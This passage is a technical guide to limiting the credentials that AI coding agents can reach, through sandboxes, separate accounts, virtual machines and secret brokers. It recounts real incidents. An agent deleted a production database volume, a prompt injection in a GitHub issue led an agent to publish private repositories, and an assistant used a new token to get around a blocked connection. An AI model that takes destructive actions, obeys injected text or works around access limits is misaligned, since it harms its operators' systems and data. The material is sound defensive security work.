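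Astrix also released a program that fetches a secret from a vault and passes it to the tool server as an environment variable at startup, so the secret doesn't have to be in the configuration file. Skverer claims that this leaves no exposed secrets on the machine, which seems too strong for a workstation. On Linux, a process can usually read the environment variables that the same user's other programs started with, so an agent running under Ana's account could probably still get the secret from the running server.

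### Computing an agent's reach

A storage place determines whether the agent can use a credential. What the agent can then do depends on what the credential opens, and on which other credentials it finds there. The following procedure finds an agent's reach:

1. List every credential that the agent can read or use.
2. For each credential, list the systems it opens.
3. Look in those systems for further credentials that the agent could read or use, and add them to the list.
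4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the new credentials until a pass adds none.

Let C₀ be the starting set of credentials, and let F(C) be the credentials available in the systems that a set C opens. Each pass computes Cₙ₊₁ = Cₙ ∪ F(Cₙ), and the procedure stops when Cₙ₊₁ = Cₙ. It always stops, because the set never shrinks and the number of credentials is finite. The agent's reach is everything that the final set opens.

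For Ana's agent, the first pass goes as follows. The details of her company's systems are fictional too.

| Credential on the laptop | Systems it opens | Further credentials there |
|---|---|---|
| SSH key | Staging server, reports server | Password for the customer data warehouse, on the reports server |
| GitHub token | Code repositories | Key for an email-sending service, in an old commit |
| Cloud profile | Cloud staging, cloud production | Staging database password, in staging. Database administrator's password and payment-provider key, in production |
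| Publishing token | Published package | None |
| Database password | Production database | None |
| Logged-in browser | Company email, company wiki | Login for the backup service, on a wiki page |

The 6 credentials open 9 systems, which contain 6 more credentials. In the second pass, these open 5 new systems, for a total of 14: the data warehouse, the email-sending service, the staging database, the payment account and the backup service. They also include the administrator's password, which opens the production database, already on the list. The backup service stores nightly copies of the production database and the contents of an old server, including a token for the customer-support system. The third pass adds that system and finds no more credentials, so the agent can use 13 credentials to reach 15 systems.

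Suppose the company makes two repairs in response to the deletion of Ana's table. It moves her database password where the agent can neither read nor use it, and it limits her cloud profile to staging. The accompanying table shows the result of each repair alone and of both together.

| Arrangement | Credentials at the start | Credentials at the end | Systems reached | Can the agent reach the production database? |
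|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 13 | 15 | Yes |
| Only the password moved | 5 | 12 | 15 | Yes, through cloud production |
| Only the cloud profile narrowed | 6 | 11 | 13 | Yes, with Ana's password |
| Both | 5 | 10 | 12 | No |

Moving only the password leaves all the same systems within the agent's reach, because the agent can still use the cloud profile to get the administrator's password. This could make an accident worse, since the administrator's account can do more than Ana's. Moving the password into a keychain that gives it to any program in Ana's session would achieve even less, because the agent would still start with all 6 credentials.

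With both repairs, the agent can no longer reach cloud production, the production database or the payment account. But it can still read last night's copy of the database through the backup service, and it may be able to delete the backups. The company can prevent this by changing the backup login and removing it from the wiki, which takes little work. The agent then loses access to the backup service and the support system, leaving 10 systems it can reach.

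The number of systems is only a rough measure, since a wiki page and a payment account count the same. A company should also note what the agent could do in each system, such as read, change or delete.

The procedure can also miss credentials that don't exist yet. Many websites send password-reset links by email, so an agent that can read Ana's mail may be able to create logins that were never on her laptop. TechRadar reports a second case from NordLayer, in which an employee wanted an assistant to read pages in Confluence, the company's documentation system, but the company's MCP connection apparently prevented this. The employee asked whether a newly created API token would provide another way in, and the assistant used the token and confirmed that it worked. A complete list therefore includes credentials that the agent could create, or that its operator could create at its suggestion.

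### Reach in the Nx and Shai-Hulud attacks

Attackers extend their reach in the same way. In August 2025, attackers obtained a publishing token for Nx, a popular tool for building software, and used it to release malicious versions. Developers who installed one ran the attackers' program under their own accounts. According to Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, the program collected environment variables and tokens for GitHub and npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. It then published them in new public repositories on the victims' GitHub accounts.

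GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* (2025) identified 2,349 distinct secrets, about half of which were still valid at the time. Its summary attributes them to 1,079 developer systems, but the analysis counted 1,079 repositories with at least one secret. Wiz observed that some users had several such repositories because the malicious package had run more than once, so the sample probably came from fewer than 1,079 machines. Wiz puts the total number of users with leaked secrets at over 1,700.

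The malicious program also started any AI coding agents it found and instructed them to search for sensitive files, but this added little. Wiz found that the searches succeeded in under a quarter of cases, and that the roughly 20,000 files taken in its sample contained fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets. Some agents refused, some had configuration problems, and many searched only the Nx folder. The attackers hardly needed the agents, since ordinary code can collect environment variables and tokens from the places they are usually stored.

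Next, the attackers made one further pass of the procedure, using the stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. GitGuardian counted 10,767 of these repositories and Wiz over 6,700, and both found thousands of valid credentials inside. GitGuardian found 11,168, about ten times as many as in the first theft.

Wiz found that almost 90% of the stolen GitHub tokens were still valid more than 24 hours after GitHub removed the repositories that exposed them. The share fell to about 5% only after GitHub revoked tokens in bulk.

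Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm in 2025 and 2026, automated the whole cycle. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), which proposes giving agents hardware-held keys, describes how the worm stole npm and GitHub tokens and republished itself in packages that its victims maintained. With Ana's publishing token, it could have republished itself in her package too. The count above includes her package as one system, however many machines install it.

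After a second wave of Shai-Hulud in November 2025, GitGuardian analyzed data from 6,943 infected machines and found 33,185 distinct secrets in 294,842 places. That is an average of about nine places per secret, possibly on different machines. The figures suggest that a password often exists in more than one place, although they don't describe a typical laptop because 59% of the machines were automated build systems. Before Ana crosses her database password off the list, she has to find every copy or, more reliably, change the password and store only the new one safely.

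### Tokens that open more than the task needs

An agent can also cause harm with a token it never reads. Ganesan lists a 2025 prompt injection against an agent that used an MCP tool server for GitHub. An attacker posted a malicious issue (a bug report or request) in a public repository. The agent followed the instructions in the issue, read the user's private repositories and published their contents in a public pull request. According to Ganesan, the root cause was that a single token covered every repository the user could access. Hiding that token from the agent would not have helped, because the tool server would still have made the requests. If the token had been limited to the public repository, the agent could not have read the private ones.

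In the PocketOS deletion, the token was both easy to find and too powerful. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that he created the token only to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to his whole account at the hosting company Railway.

The token let the agent delete the storage volume that held the database's files, so it didn't need a database password. Moving only the database password would have failed at PocketOS, as it does for Ana, because another credential controlled the system underneath.

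The token also gave access to the backups. Before Railway recovered the data, Crane reported that the backups had disappeared with the volume and that the newest copy he could restore was three months old. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion also made the backups appear unavailable to the customer. Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters and has since added a delay before deleting the customer's own backups.

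When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what led it to run a command, but the token would have allowed the deletion whatever the reason.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether he could have used a narrower token. Crane writes that every Railway token had full power over the account. Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed and that a project token can cover just one environment, such as staging, but he concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. A token for staging alone should have prevented the deletion of a production volume. But the workspace and project tokens limit where the holder can act rather than which operations it can perform, and Abdelwahab describes no token that could only change domains.

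Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known it could delete volumes. His purpose in making it did not limit what it could do. So the list of systems in step 2 has to come from the permissions the service grants, which may be much wider than a token's name or purpose suggests.

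## Running the agent under an account of its own

Ana's company can narrow her credentials one at a time, but she can also start the agent where it can't access most of them. Because Linux checks file access by user, an agent with its own account can't open her SSH key even if it has the file's path. A virtual machine, a simulated computer running as a program on a real one, isolates the agent further because her files aren't on the virtual machine's disk.

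The table lists five arrangements from weakest to strongest, assuming that Ana doesn't copy her own credentials into the new environment, since a copied password works there too.

| Arrangement | Disk | Origin | Reach | Cost in daily work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox under Ana's account | Partly separate. The sandbox limits writes, but usually not reads | Shared | Smaller only where the sandbox blocks a file or a site | Low. Some tools fail until she changes the settings |
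| Separate local account | Separate, if her home folder is closed to it | Separate on the laptop, but services see the same network address | The agent's own credentials and any in shared folders | Moderate. She has to set up tools again and manage file permissions |
| Separate desktop session | As for a separate account | As for a separate account, and the agent can use a browser and clipboard of its own | As for a separate account | Moderate. The second desktop also uses memory |
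| Virtual machine | Separate, except for folders she shares with it | Separate machine, usually with the same network address | What she puts into it | High. It needs its own tools, updates and copy of the project |
| Remote machine | Separate | Separate machine and network address | What she gives it | High. She pays for it and can't use local files or programs directly |

These can be combined. OpenAI's Codex, for example, uses both a sandbox and separate accounts on Windows.

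### A sandbox under the operator's account

Claude Code has a sandbox for shell commands, but it is off by default, according to Anthropic. The operator turns it on with the command `/sandbox` or in a settings file. The sandbox works on macOS, Linux and WSL2, a Linux environment that runs inside Windows. On Windows itself, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox. By default, it also does this if the sandbox can't start, for instance because a required program is missing, but one setting makes Claude Code exit instead. Anthropic suggests testing the sandbox by asking the agent to create a file in the home folder and seeing whether it fails.

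With the sandbox on, a command can write to the project folder and a temporary folder. It can reach the network only through a proxy on the laptop, which checks each site against a list that starts empty. But it can read almost the entire computer, including credential files, and the sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to block. By default, the sandbox does much more to stop the agent from changing Ana's files than from reading her passwords.

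She can block them herself. Under the setting `sandbox.credentials`, she lists files, folders and environment variables with the mode `deny`. Sandboxed commands then can't read those files, and Claude Code removes the variables before each command starts. Anthropic's example blocks the SSH folder and the file with Amazon cloud logins, and removes tokens for GitHub and npm. A broader setting blocks the home folder and other places with user files, apart from the folders the agent is working in. (Another mode gives commands a placeholder instead of the secret, which the next section covers.)

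These entries apply only to shell commands. Claude Code's own tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages run outside the sandbox and follow separate permission rules. If Ana blocks her settings file only in the sandbox, shell commands can't read it, but the built-in Read tool still can. A permission rule that denies the Read tool access to the file also blocks shell commands from reading it, because Claude Code adds such rules to the sandbox's configuration. Local tool servers and hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points) also run outside the sandbox, with Ana's full access. To confine them, she has to run the whole Claude Code process inside a boundary. Anthropic offers a research preview of a program that does this, and warns that sandboxing shell commands is not sufficient on its own for fully unattended work.

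The sandbox also interferes with some ordinary work. Docker, a program for running software in containers, is incompatible with it. On macOS, Git can't connect to a server over SSH from inside it. Most database clients ignore the proxy settings, so they can't connect even to a server that Ana has approved.

When a command fails for such a reason, Claude Code may retry it outside the sandbox. In manual mode the operator sees a prompt first, in automatic mode a classifier decides whether to allow it, and in the mode that bypasses permission checks the retry runs without either. A strict setting turns these retries off.

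If Ana's agent had been Claude Code with the sandbox on, a test that tried to clear the production database would probably have failed to connect. Without that strict setting, the agent might then have run the same test outside the sandbox with her password while she slept. The database would have recorded the deletion exactly as before, because a sandboxed process still runs under her account and uses her connection.

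### Two designs for Codex on Windows

Codex had no sandbox on Windows when Wiesen joined its team in September 2025. Users had to approve nearly every command, including reads, or let Codex do anything they could do themselves.

None of Windows' existing isolation features suited the job. AppContainer, its built-in sandbox for applications, works best when a program's developer knows in advance what the program will need, but a coding agent may start any tool on the machine. Windows can also assign trust levels to processes and folders, but marking Ana's project as low-trust would let every low-trust process write to it, not only those that Codex starts.

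OpenAI therefore built its own sandbox. The first version needed no administrator rights and ran commands under the real user's account. Windows identifies users and groups by security identifiers, or SIDs, and a program can create a SID that doesn't belong to any real user. Codex created one called `sandbox-write` and gave it permission to change the project folder, except for a few subfolders such as the one that holds Git's data.

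Codex then ran each command with a write-restricted token, a version of the user's access token that makes Windows check every write twice. Both the user's account and at least one SID on a short list, which included `sandbox-write`, had to have permission. If a command tried to change a file in Ana's documents folder, the first check would succeed and the second would normally fail. Reads had no second check, so the command could read whatever she could.

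This worked for files but not for the network. Without administrator rights, Codex couldn't add firewall rules, so it changed environment variables to send common tools to a dead address. Programs that ignored those variables could still connect. Even with administrator rights, Wiesen found no kind of firewall rule that fitted:

- A rule for the user would have blocked Ana's own programs as well, since they ran under the same account.
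- A rule for `codex.exe` would have missed the Git and Python processes that Codex started, and a rule for `python.exe` would have blocked all of Ana's Python programs.
- A rule for a port or an address would have restricted one kind of traffic, when the aim was to restrict one group of processes.
- A rule for the `sandbox-write` SID was impossible, because Windows Firewall can't match that part of a token.

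Because the agent's processes had no account of their own, a firewall rule couldn't distinguish them from the operator's, and neither could a person reading the logs.

The second version gives them one. It works as follows:

1. A setup program runs with administrator rights and creates two local accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`. It encrypts their passwords and stores them where neither account can read them. It also adds firewall rules that block all outgoing connections from the offline account.
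2. When the model requests a command, `codex.exe`, which still runs as the real user, starts a small helper program under one of the two accounts.
3. The helper creates a write-restricted token for that account and starts the command with it. Codex needs the helper because Windows wouldn't reliably let `codex.exe` start a process with another account's restricted token.

This solved the firewall problem, but the new accounts couldn't open the real user's profile folder, so their commands couldn't read many of the files they needed. Because OpenAI wanted the sandbox to have the same read access as the real user, the setup program gives the new accounts permission to read that folder and the folders for Windows and installed programs.

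Running the agent under a separate account does not by itself keep it out of the operator's files. If Ana used Codex on Windows, its commands would run under another account but could still read most of her profile, except for files with stricter permissions, as SSH keys often have. If a command under the online account used her database password, Windows could record that account as the owner of the process, but the database would record her database account and home IP address. The separate account would therefore help an investigator only if they had access to her laptop.

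OpenAI's Codex guide *Windows* explains how to let the sandbox read an additional folder. It doesn't list any credential folders that the sandbox excludes, so operators shouldn't assume it excludes any. To test whether Codex can read a credential folder, they can put a harmless file there and ask Codex to print it, although a key file in the same folder may have different permissions.

Both versions are still in use. OpenAI calls the second one "elevated" and recommends it, but some companies' computers block the creation of local accounts or changes to the firewall. Codex can then fall back to the first version, which runs its commands under the operator's account. So an investigator who finds no trace of the sandbox accounts in a laptop's records can't conclude that the operator typed the commands.

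### A new account on Linux or macOS

On Linux and macOS, Ana can set up a separate account with ordinary system tools. On her Linux laptop, she would do the following:

1. Create a standard user called `agent`, with no right to use `sudo`. Linux gives it a new number, such as 1001. She should also keep it out of the group that controls Docker, because membership usually amounts to administrator rights.
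2. Close her home directory with `chmod 700`, so that only she can enter it. Some systems let other users look inside by default.
3. Create a project folder outside her home directory and a group that contains both accounts. She gives the group permission to read and write there, and sets the folder so that new files belong to the group.
4. Install the agent's software and build tools for the new account, and give it only the credentials it needs.
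5. Start the agent with `sudo -u agent -i`, which gives it a fresh environment instead of a copy of hers.

The last step matters because a closed home directory doesn't protect a token that the agent inherits in an environment variable. The new account also can't use Ana's ssh-agent, because only she can open its socket, and it normally can't read the environment variables of her running programs.

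On macOS, she can create the account in the system settings and put the project in a subfolder of `/Users/Shared`. The new account gets its own keychain. Ordinary macOS accounts usually belong to a common group, so she should check both what that group can read and what everyone can read.

Starting the agent through `sudo` also improves the laptop's records. The process has user ID 1001, but its audit login ID is still Ana's 1000. If the audit system is on, its log can show that the agent's account ran a command and that the session began with Ana's login. The log doesn't prove that a model chose the command, because Ana could open a shell as `agent` and type it herself.

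If Ana's credentials are in the usual places, closing her home directory protects five of the six: her SSH key, GitHub token, cloud profile, publishing token and browser profile. The sixth is the database password in the project's settings file, which goes to the shared folder if she moves the whole project there. The agent would then start with one credential instead of six and reach one system instead of 15. But that system is the production database, so the agent could still delete the table.

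Ana therefore has to remove the production password from the project before she shares it. Suppose she replaces it with the staging database password and gives the agent a new GitHub token for the company's code repositories. The agent then starts with 2 credentials, but an old commit still contains the key for the email-sending service. Under the procedure from the previous section, the agent ends with 3 credentials and 3 systems, compared with 13 and 15 originally. If the company replaces the email key, the agent ends with 2 credentials and 2 systems.

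Ana will also eventually run the code that the agent writes in the shared folder. If she runs its tests from her own terminal without reading them, they run as user 1000 with access to everything in her home directory. She can avoid this by running them under the agent's account, or by reviewing changes before she copies them into a project of her own.

A separate account also causes smaller annoyances. Files sometimes end up with permissions that stop one account from editing what the other created. By default, Git refuses to work in a repository that another user owns until the person marks it as safe. None of these problems is difficult to fix, but each interrupts someone who only wanted to start an agent.

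### Separate desktop sessions on Windows

A separate account is enough for an agent that works through commands, but one that clicks and types in graphical programs also needs a desktop. If it uses Ana's desktop, it can see her windows, paste from her clipboard and work in the browser where she is logged in.

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes agent workspace, the company's first attempt to build separate accounts and desktops for agents into Windows. Each agent has its own account and works in a separate Windows session while the user keeps working in hers. The feature is off by default, only an administrator can turn it on, and it then applies to everyone who uses the computer. Microsoft last updated the description in December 2025 and still called the feature a preview.

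An agent in the workspace can request access to the user's Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos folders. Later preview versions ask the user for consent by default and let her choose, for each agent, to always allow access, be asked every time or refuse. This access is narrower than the read access Codex gives its sandbox accounts. SSH keys and cloud logins are usually in other folders, but an agent with access to Documents could read the settings file of a project stored there.

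The newer system is Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). A developer or administrator lists the files and network destinations that an agent may use, and the operating system enforces the list. Microsoft released an early preview in June 2026 and made MXC generally available on Windows 11 on October 7, according to IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* describes four types of container:

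- Process containers run in the user's own session and suit quick tasks such as running code that a model has written.
- Session containers have their own Windows account, desktop and clipboard.
- WSL containers run Linux tools on Windows.
- Micro-VMs are small virtual machines, and the only type that Clubic calls experimental.

Session containers come closest to giving the agent an identity of its own on the laptop. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) explains that Windows gives the session a local or cloud-issued identity and attributes all activity in the container to that identity. The first preview supported only sessions that nobody interacts with, but Clubic now describes session containers as suitable for agents that operate graphical programs.

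Process containers leave the agent in the user's session. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* says that Windows can tag the agent's processes and access tokens for attribution. Such a tag could distinguish Ana's actions from her agent's in the laptop's records without a second account, but it wouldn't change the name that a remote database receives.

The feature that would let a company distinguish an agent's activity from a user's across its systems was not ready at the October release. Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, says that Entra, the company's identity service, will "soon" help do this. Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) also lists these identity controls among the features left for later, along with central management of the containers' rules. In November, Noureen (2026) wrote in *Microsoft Expands Windows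 Security for AI and Enterprise IT* that companies would still need new governance processes and stronger identity management for agents.

IlSoftware.it reports that MXC's process containers use mechanisms based on AppContainer on Windows. OpenAI had rejected AppContainer, which Wiesen found too restrictive for an agent with unpredictable needs. MXC has a learning mode that blocks forbidden operations and records each attempt, so a developer can see what a task required and add it to the list of allowed operations. This makes the approach more practical for repeated work, but the next bug may still require a file that no earlier one did. Clubic reports that Codex now supports MXC, and Exame reports that support from Anthropic is planned.

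### Virtual machines and remote machines

Accounts, sandboxes and sessions on one laptop all rely on the same kernel to keep them apart, while a virtual machine has its own kernel. Anthropic says a dedicated virtual machine provides the strongest separation and recommends it when a company's security policy requires separate kernels. On Linux, containers such as Docker's provide an intermediate level of separation, since they give the agent its own view of the files but share the host's kernel.

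Any of these boundaries can fail. Microsoft cites research showing that language models are becoming able to escape sandboxes. It is therefore planning micro-VMs, which should isolate high-risk work more strongly than a process container while using fewer resources than a full virtual machine.

A virtual machine protects only what stays outside it. Many people share folders with it to avoid copying files back and forth, and if Ana shares her whole home directory, the agent can read the same credentials as before. Anthropic advises operators to check which folders are writable, which credentials the agent can reach inside the virtual machine, and which network connections it can make. Network access matters because an agent that can read a file and use the network can leak the file. Isolation also doesn't stop the files the agent reads from going to the model's provider.

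A virtual machine on Ana's laptop normally uses her home connection, so its traffic reaches a remote service from the same IP address as the laptop's. A remote machine has its own address, so if her agent had run on one and used her database password at 02:14, the log would have shown her account with an unfamiliar address. The company could also have configured the database to refuse connections from that address, which would have blocked the agent without blocking Ana.

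Some vendors offer ready-made remote machines for agents. Claude Code's cloud sessions, for example, limit the agent to a default list of sites. A company can run these sessions on its own infrastructure instead of Anthropic's, but then it is responsible for isolation, network limits and Git credentials. Microsoft sells Windows 365 for Agents, which gives the agent a cloud computer that the customer manages and can delete if an attacker takes control of the agent.

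### The case against stronger separation

OpenAI considered running Codex in Windows Sandbox but decided against it. Windows Sandbox starts a fresh desktop in a lightweight virtual machine and deletes everything in it when the session ends. Wiesen acknowledges that it would have provided a much stronger boundary and that it runs far more kinds of software than AppContainer. But Codex needs to work directly with the user's project, tools and settings, and a temporary desktop would have required setup and a way to pass files in and out. Windows Sandbox also isn't available on Windows Home, so many users couldn't have used it.

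This objection is serious because a developer's project may depend on a particular compiler version, a local database and settings she changed years ago and has forgotten. An agent on a clean machine can spend its first hour on problems that don't exist on her laptop, and a fix that works there may fail on hers. If separation causes enough trouble, people will switch it off or give the agent full access, which leaves them less protected than they would be with a modest sandbox they could have kept on.

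However, the objection is much stronger for tools than for credentials. An agent that fixes a failing test may well need Ana's compiler and package settings, but it has no use for her browser profile or her company's production cloud login. Codex's designers gave the sandbox accounts read access to the whole profile because they couldn't predict which files a task would need. They could keep most of that access and still deny the common credential folders by default, and so could Anthropic with Claude Code's sandbox. Some tasks would then fail until the operator made an exception, but she would know which credential she was giving the agent.

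For Ana's daily work, a separate local account seems the best compromise. Setup takes her an afternoon and file permissions cause some trouble, but once the production password is out of the project, the agent can no longer reach production. For jobs that run overnight, a remote machine is worth the extra effort, because nobody is there to notice a mistake and the different address makes the agent's requests easier to recognize.

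Neither a separate account nor a separate machine helps when the task itself requires access to production. If Ana asks the agent to correct a customer's record in the production database, the agent needs some way to use a credential for that database. If she copies her password into the agent's new home directory, the agent can once again delete the table under her name.

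## Letting the agent use a secret it cannot read

The agent can work in the production database without a copy of Ana's password if a broker logs in for it. A broker is a separate program that holds a secret and uses it on the agent's behalf without handing it over. Anthropic suggests this for companies that need more protection than Claude Code's defaults provide. A proxy outside the agent's environment adds the API key to each request, so the agent can call the service without seeing the key.

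### One request through a broker

Suppose Ana's agent has fixed a bug and wants to open a pull request on GitHub. Instead of her token, it has a placeholder, a made-up string that GitHub would reject. The request goes through these steps:

1. A command on the laptop sends the request to the broker, with the placeholder where the token belongs.
2. The broker identifies the caller and checks the destination and the action against its rules. A rule might allow new pull requests in one repository and nothing else.
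3. If the rules allow the request, the broker replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request to GitHub.
4. GitHub checks the token, opens the pull request and replies.
5. The broker removes the token from the reply, in case GitHub has repeated it, and passes the reply to the command.
6. The broker records the time, the caller, the request and its own decision, but not the token.

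The system has to authorize a call before it replaces the placeholder with the secret. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway on a separate machine that fills in placeholders only after it has authorized the call, so a rejected request never contains the secret.

Some brokers don't use a placeholder. In ZenML's example, an agent requests a page from an internal wiki without sending a token. The proxy logs that it added the login header, and the wiki logs an authenticated request.

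*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) adds a step at the beginning, in which the agent asks for permission for one kind of action, such as sending a certain type of request to a certain address. If the rules allow it, the broker issues a handle, a reference that works only in that session and for a limited time and number of calls. The broker also checks the structure of each request and rejects login headers that the agent supplies.

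The broker has to read and change the request to insert a token, but normal web encryption prevents this because it runs all the way from the command to GitHub. The command therefore has to accept the broker's certificate in place of GitHub's. The broker can then decrypt the request, insert the token, and send the request to GitHub over a second encrypted connection.

Removing secrets from replies is less reliable. A broker that searches for the exact token will miss it if the reply encodes it differently, and it can't search for a secret it doesn't already have. For example, if the rules let the agent create a new token, the reply will contain that token and the agent can copy it.

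### ssh-agent as an early broker

Developers have used a broker for SSH keys for decades. Miller's *Secure Shell (SSH) Agent Protocol* specifies how programs like ssh-agent work. A client sends the data to sign and the public half of the key to use, and gets back a signature or a failure message.

Miller acknowledges that an attacker who can't copy a key may still be able to use it, because the protocol has no authentication of its own.

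ssh-agent also has no control over what happens after the login. Once the server accepts the signature, commands go straight from the SSH program to the server, so ssh-agent can't allow someone to list files but not delete them. Jin and colleagues rejected a signing interface for CapSeal because its misuse is hard to limit. Their broker opens the SSH connection and runs the command itself, after checking the server's identity, the user name, the start of the command and the number of arguments. They concede that developers who forward ssh-agent to other machines would have to change how they work.

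### Placeholders in Claude Code

Claude Code's sandbox includes a broker for web requests. If Ana sets a credential's mode to `mask`, sandboxed commands get a placeholder that changes each session. The sandbox's proxy, which runs on her laptop outside the sandbox, inserts the real value when a request goes to a host she has approved for that credential. In Anthropic's example, the proxy inserts a GitHub token only in requests to `api.github.com`.

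If Ana doesn't name a host, the proxy inserts the token into requests to every site the sandbox is allowed to contact, so she should always name one. Claude Code ignores masking settings in a project's own files. Otherwise, a malicious repository could direct her token to an attacker's server.

Masking works only if the proxy can decrypt web traffic, an experimental option that Ana has to turn on. If she forgets, GitHub receives the placeholder and rejects the login, but nothing leaks. When she masks a file, she can give Claude Code a search pattern that marks the secret part, but if the pattern matches nothing, commands on Linux can by default read the real file. On macOS, Claude Code can't mask files, so it blocks access to them.

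Requests to Amazon's cloud need different treatment because the client signs each one with its secret. Replacing the placeholder would leave the wrong signature, so the proxy signs the request again with the real key. It can't re-sign some requests, such as streaming uploads, so those fail.

Masking has the same gaps as the rest of the sandbox. For example, it doesn't cover the built-in Read tool or commands that Claude Code retries outside the sandbox. Most database drivers also can't use the proxy, so masking would hide Ana's production password from the agent's commands without letting those commands use it.

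### Git credentials outside the agent's machine

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a stricter arrangement that the company uses for cloud sessions. Git logs in to a proxy with a limited credential made for this purpose. The proxy checks the credential and the contents of the request, including whether a push goes to the configured branch. It then attaches the real token and sends the request to GitHub.

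HelixML sells software for running coding agents on a company's own hardware. In its system, the agent's Git doesn't push to GitHub at all. Each task runs in its own container, and the project's remote, the server that Git pushes to, is a copy of the repository that Helix hosts. HelixML's *Your agent shouldn't be you* (2026) describes what happens:

1. When a session starts, Helix creates a key and records the session, task, project, organization and human owner it belongs to.
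2. The agent pushes its commits to the copy with this key.
3. Helix looks up the key and finds the two branches that the task may change, its own feature branch and one for design documents. It rejects a push to any other branch.
4. Helix pushes the accepted commits to GitHub with a credential that was never in the container.

Helix deletes the key when the container's desktop shuts down. A task that hangs keeps its key until somebody stops it, but the key works only on those two branches. HelixML also admits that the agent gets a success message before GitHub has accepted the commits. If GitHub rejects them, Helix undoes the push to its copy, and the agent doesn't find out until it next fetches changes.

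Anthropic has since extended the separation beyond Git in Managed Agents, its hosted service for running agents. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* explains that a harness often runs in the same container as the files it works on, which puts the agent and the code it runs "right next to your credentials." In Managed Agents, the harness runs separately from the sandbox where code runs. Pluto Security, an outside firm that tested the service, reports that credentials in the service's vault never enter the sandbox and that a proxy adds them to requests. The firm also warns that the sandbox has unrestricted internet access by default, so an agent could send data obtained through the proxy to another site.

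Many systems protect only some credentials this way. NVIDIA keeps the language model's key outside its OpenShell sandbox, where a router adds it to requests, but puts other services' credentials inside. Helix has built its broker only for Git. When a task needs a third-party tool server, Helix puts the user's own token for that service in the container, and the token stays valid after the task ends. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, finds that agent software generally still lacks standard practices for protecting credentials.

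### What a broker prevents

A broker prevents the agent from copying a secret, so an attacker who controls the agent can't use the secret elsewhere or later. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for healthcare, says that an attacker who takes over the agent can use the design's proxy but doesn't get the keys. The company can then end the attacker's access by stopping the agent or the proxy, without replacing every key.

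Jin and colleagues tested CapSeal against two systems that gave the agent its credentials directly. In trials with prompts designed to make the agent reveal an API key, the key leaked every time with the direct systems and never with CapSeal. SSH keys didn't leak in any system. CapSeal's broker added about 0.15 milliseconds to a typical web request and 0.2 milliseconds to an SSH command, so speed is no reason to avoid using a broker.

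The experiment shows that CapSeal's broker hid the API key, but not that its rules prevented any misuse. Other prompts tried to make the agent use a credential for a forbidden host or command, and these attempts failed in all three systems.

An agent can do harm even within good rules. An agent that may push to a branch can push bad code there, and one that may read customer records can publish them if it has a way to send data out. A broker should list the actions it permits and refuse all others, because nobody can list every harmful action in advance. Anthropic has found that more capable models are better at reaching a goal by unexpected routes, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

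The agent may also bypass the broker. *aiAuthZ* lists remedies from weakest to strongest: checking the harness's settings for built-in tools that duplicate the gateway's, putting the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway, and keeping secrets only on the gateway. The last is strongest because a tool that bypasses the gateway then has nothing to log in with. A broker therefore achieves little for Ana while the old password still works and a copy remains in her settings file.

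### The confused deputy

A broker has permissions that its callers lack, which creates a problem that predates AI agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in a system folder, so the staff had given it permission to write to any file there. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

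A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority for them. The compiler had one authority from the user and another from its special permission, with no way to specify which one to use. Hardy considered having it check file names, but users had good reasons to name files in other folders, and the programmers would have had to update the list of sensitive files constantly. He preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. The user would have needed a capability for the billing file and wouldn't have had one. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, later proved that capabilities and ordinary access control are fundamentally different.

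*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as a form of the same problem, in which untrusted text causes the agent to act with the user's authority. A broker often can't detect this, because the request comes from the right agent and is for something the agent is allowed to do.

The broker can become a confused deputy too. Suppose it inserts the real token wherever the placeholder appears in a request. A prompt injection could then tell the agent to post a public GitHub comment containing the placeholder. Because GitHub is an approved destination, the broker would insert the token and send the comment, making the token public. A safer broker inserts the token only in the login header.

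A careless address check can also send a credential to the wrong server. In August 2026, HelixML found that its software identified its own tool servers by the path in their address, ignoring the host name. When a third-party server had a similar path, the software sent the request to Helix's proxy instead, along with the login header meant for the third-party server. Nobody had attacked the system. HelixML eventually removed the check, and its central software now supplies the complete address.

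CapSeal's handles and Helix's session keys work somewhat like capabilities, because each stands for a specific permission. Two agents using the same Helix server can't change each other's feature branches, even though the credential Helix uses at GitHub may cover both. But a prompt injection can still make an agent misuse the branch its session key opens.

### How a broker recognizes its caller

If Ana is allowed to delete tables and her agent is not, the broker must distinguish her requests from the agent's. CapSeal's broker uses the operating system to identify the process at the other end of a local connection, so a caller can't simply claim another name. Miller suggests a similar check for programs like ssh-agent. The kernel reports the process's user ID reliably, but that ID can't distinguish Ana from her agent if they share an account, because both will have the same one, such as 1000.

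The table compares ways to tell them apart.

| Method | What the broker learns | How the agent could still pass as Ana |
|---|---|---|
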